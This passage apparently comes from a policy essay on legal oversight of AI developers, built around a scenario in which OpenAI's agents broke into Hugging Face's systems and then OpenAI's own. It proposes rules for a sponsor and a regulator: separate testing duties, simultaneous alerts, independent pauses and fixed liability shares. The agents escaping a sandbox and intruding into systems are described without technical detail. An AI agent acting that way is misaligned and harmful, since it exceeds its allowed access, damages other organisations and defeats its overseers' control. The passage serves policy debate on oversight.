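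After Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July, a regulator that received reports from both companies might have connected the two cases sooner. Hugging Face's investigation had found the name of OpenAI's package store, but OpenAI didn't yet suspect its own agents. A sponsor that worked only with OpenAI wouldn't have had both companies' reports. Connecting the cases on 17 July instead of 20 July could have stopped the agents before they broke into more of OpenAI's own systems, though it would have been too late to protect Hugging Face.

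OpenAI could presumably afford whatever it owed Hugging Face, so it didn't matter much who would have to pay if OpenAI couldn't. That would matter if agents shut down a country's hospitals, because the developer might not be able to cover the damage.

### Rules that stop the sponsor and regulator blaming each other

If both overseers had been in place and the break-in had still happened, the regulator would have pointed out that the sponsor had staff in the building. The sponsor would have replied that the regulator had received the same alert and hadn't objected. The law could invalidate both excuses with four rules.

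The law should first give each body separate duties. It could require the sponsor to test the sandbox before each dangerous evaluation, and the regulator to test the sponsor, for example by planting a fault and seeing whether the sponsor notices. Neither could cite the other's work as proof that it had done its own. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention that NASA has a separate team, with its own managers and budget, check software that astronauts' lives depend on. The FAA's arrangement with Boeing lacked most of that separation.

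Serious alerts should also go to both bodies at the same time, without going through the developer's managers first. At Boeing, concerns usually went through managers first. The rule should cover any agent that gets past a control, even if it does no harm. Each body would have to record its decision and reasons within a day, so that neither could claim to have been waiting for the other.

Either body should be able to stop a run for a few days on its own authority, and neither should be able to cancel the other's order. This would mean more mistaken stops. If each body wrongly stopped 5 per cent of safe runs, and their mistakes were unrelated, nearly 10 per cent of safe runs would be stopped (1 − 0.95 × 0.95). That error rate is tolerable for a three-day pause in an internal test but not for a three-month ban on a product, so a longer stop should need written reasons from the regulator and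 a judge's approval.

The law should also fix in advance who pays and when. It would be better to make the sponsor pay a small share of every claim, say 5 per cent up to $500 million, than to make it pay only once the developer has run out of money. On a claim of $20 million, the developer would pay $19 million and the sponsor $1 million. If the sponsor paid only after the developer ran out of money, a sponsor of a company as rich as OpenAI would almost never pay anything and would have little reason to be careful.

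Now suppose the harm is $10 billion and the developer can pay only $4 billion. The sponsor pays $500 million, an industry fund pays its limit of $3 billion, and the state pays the remaining $2.5 billion. The victims wouldn't have to prove that either the sponsor or the regulator had been careless. The sponsor and the government could argue about that in a separate case, after the victims had their money.
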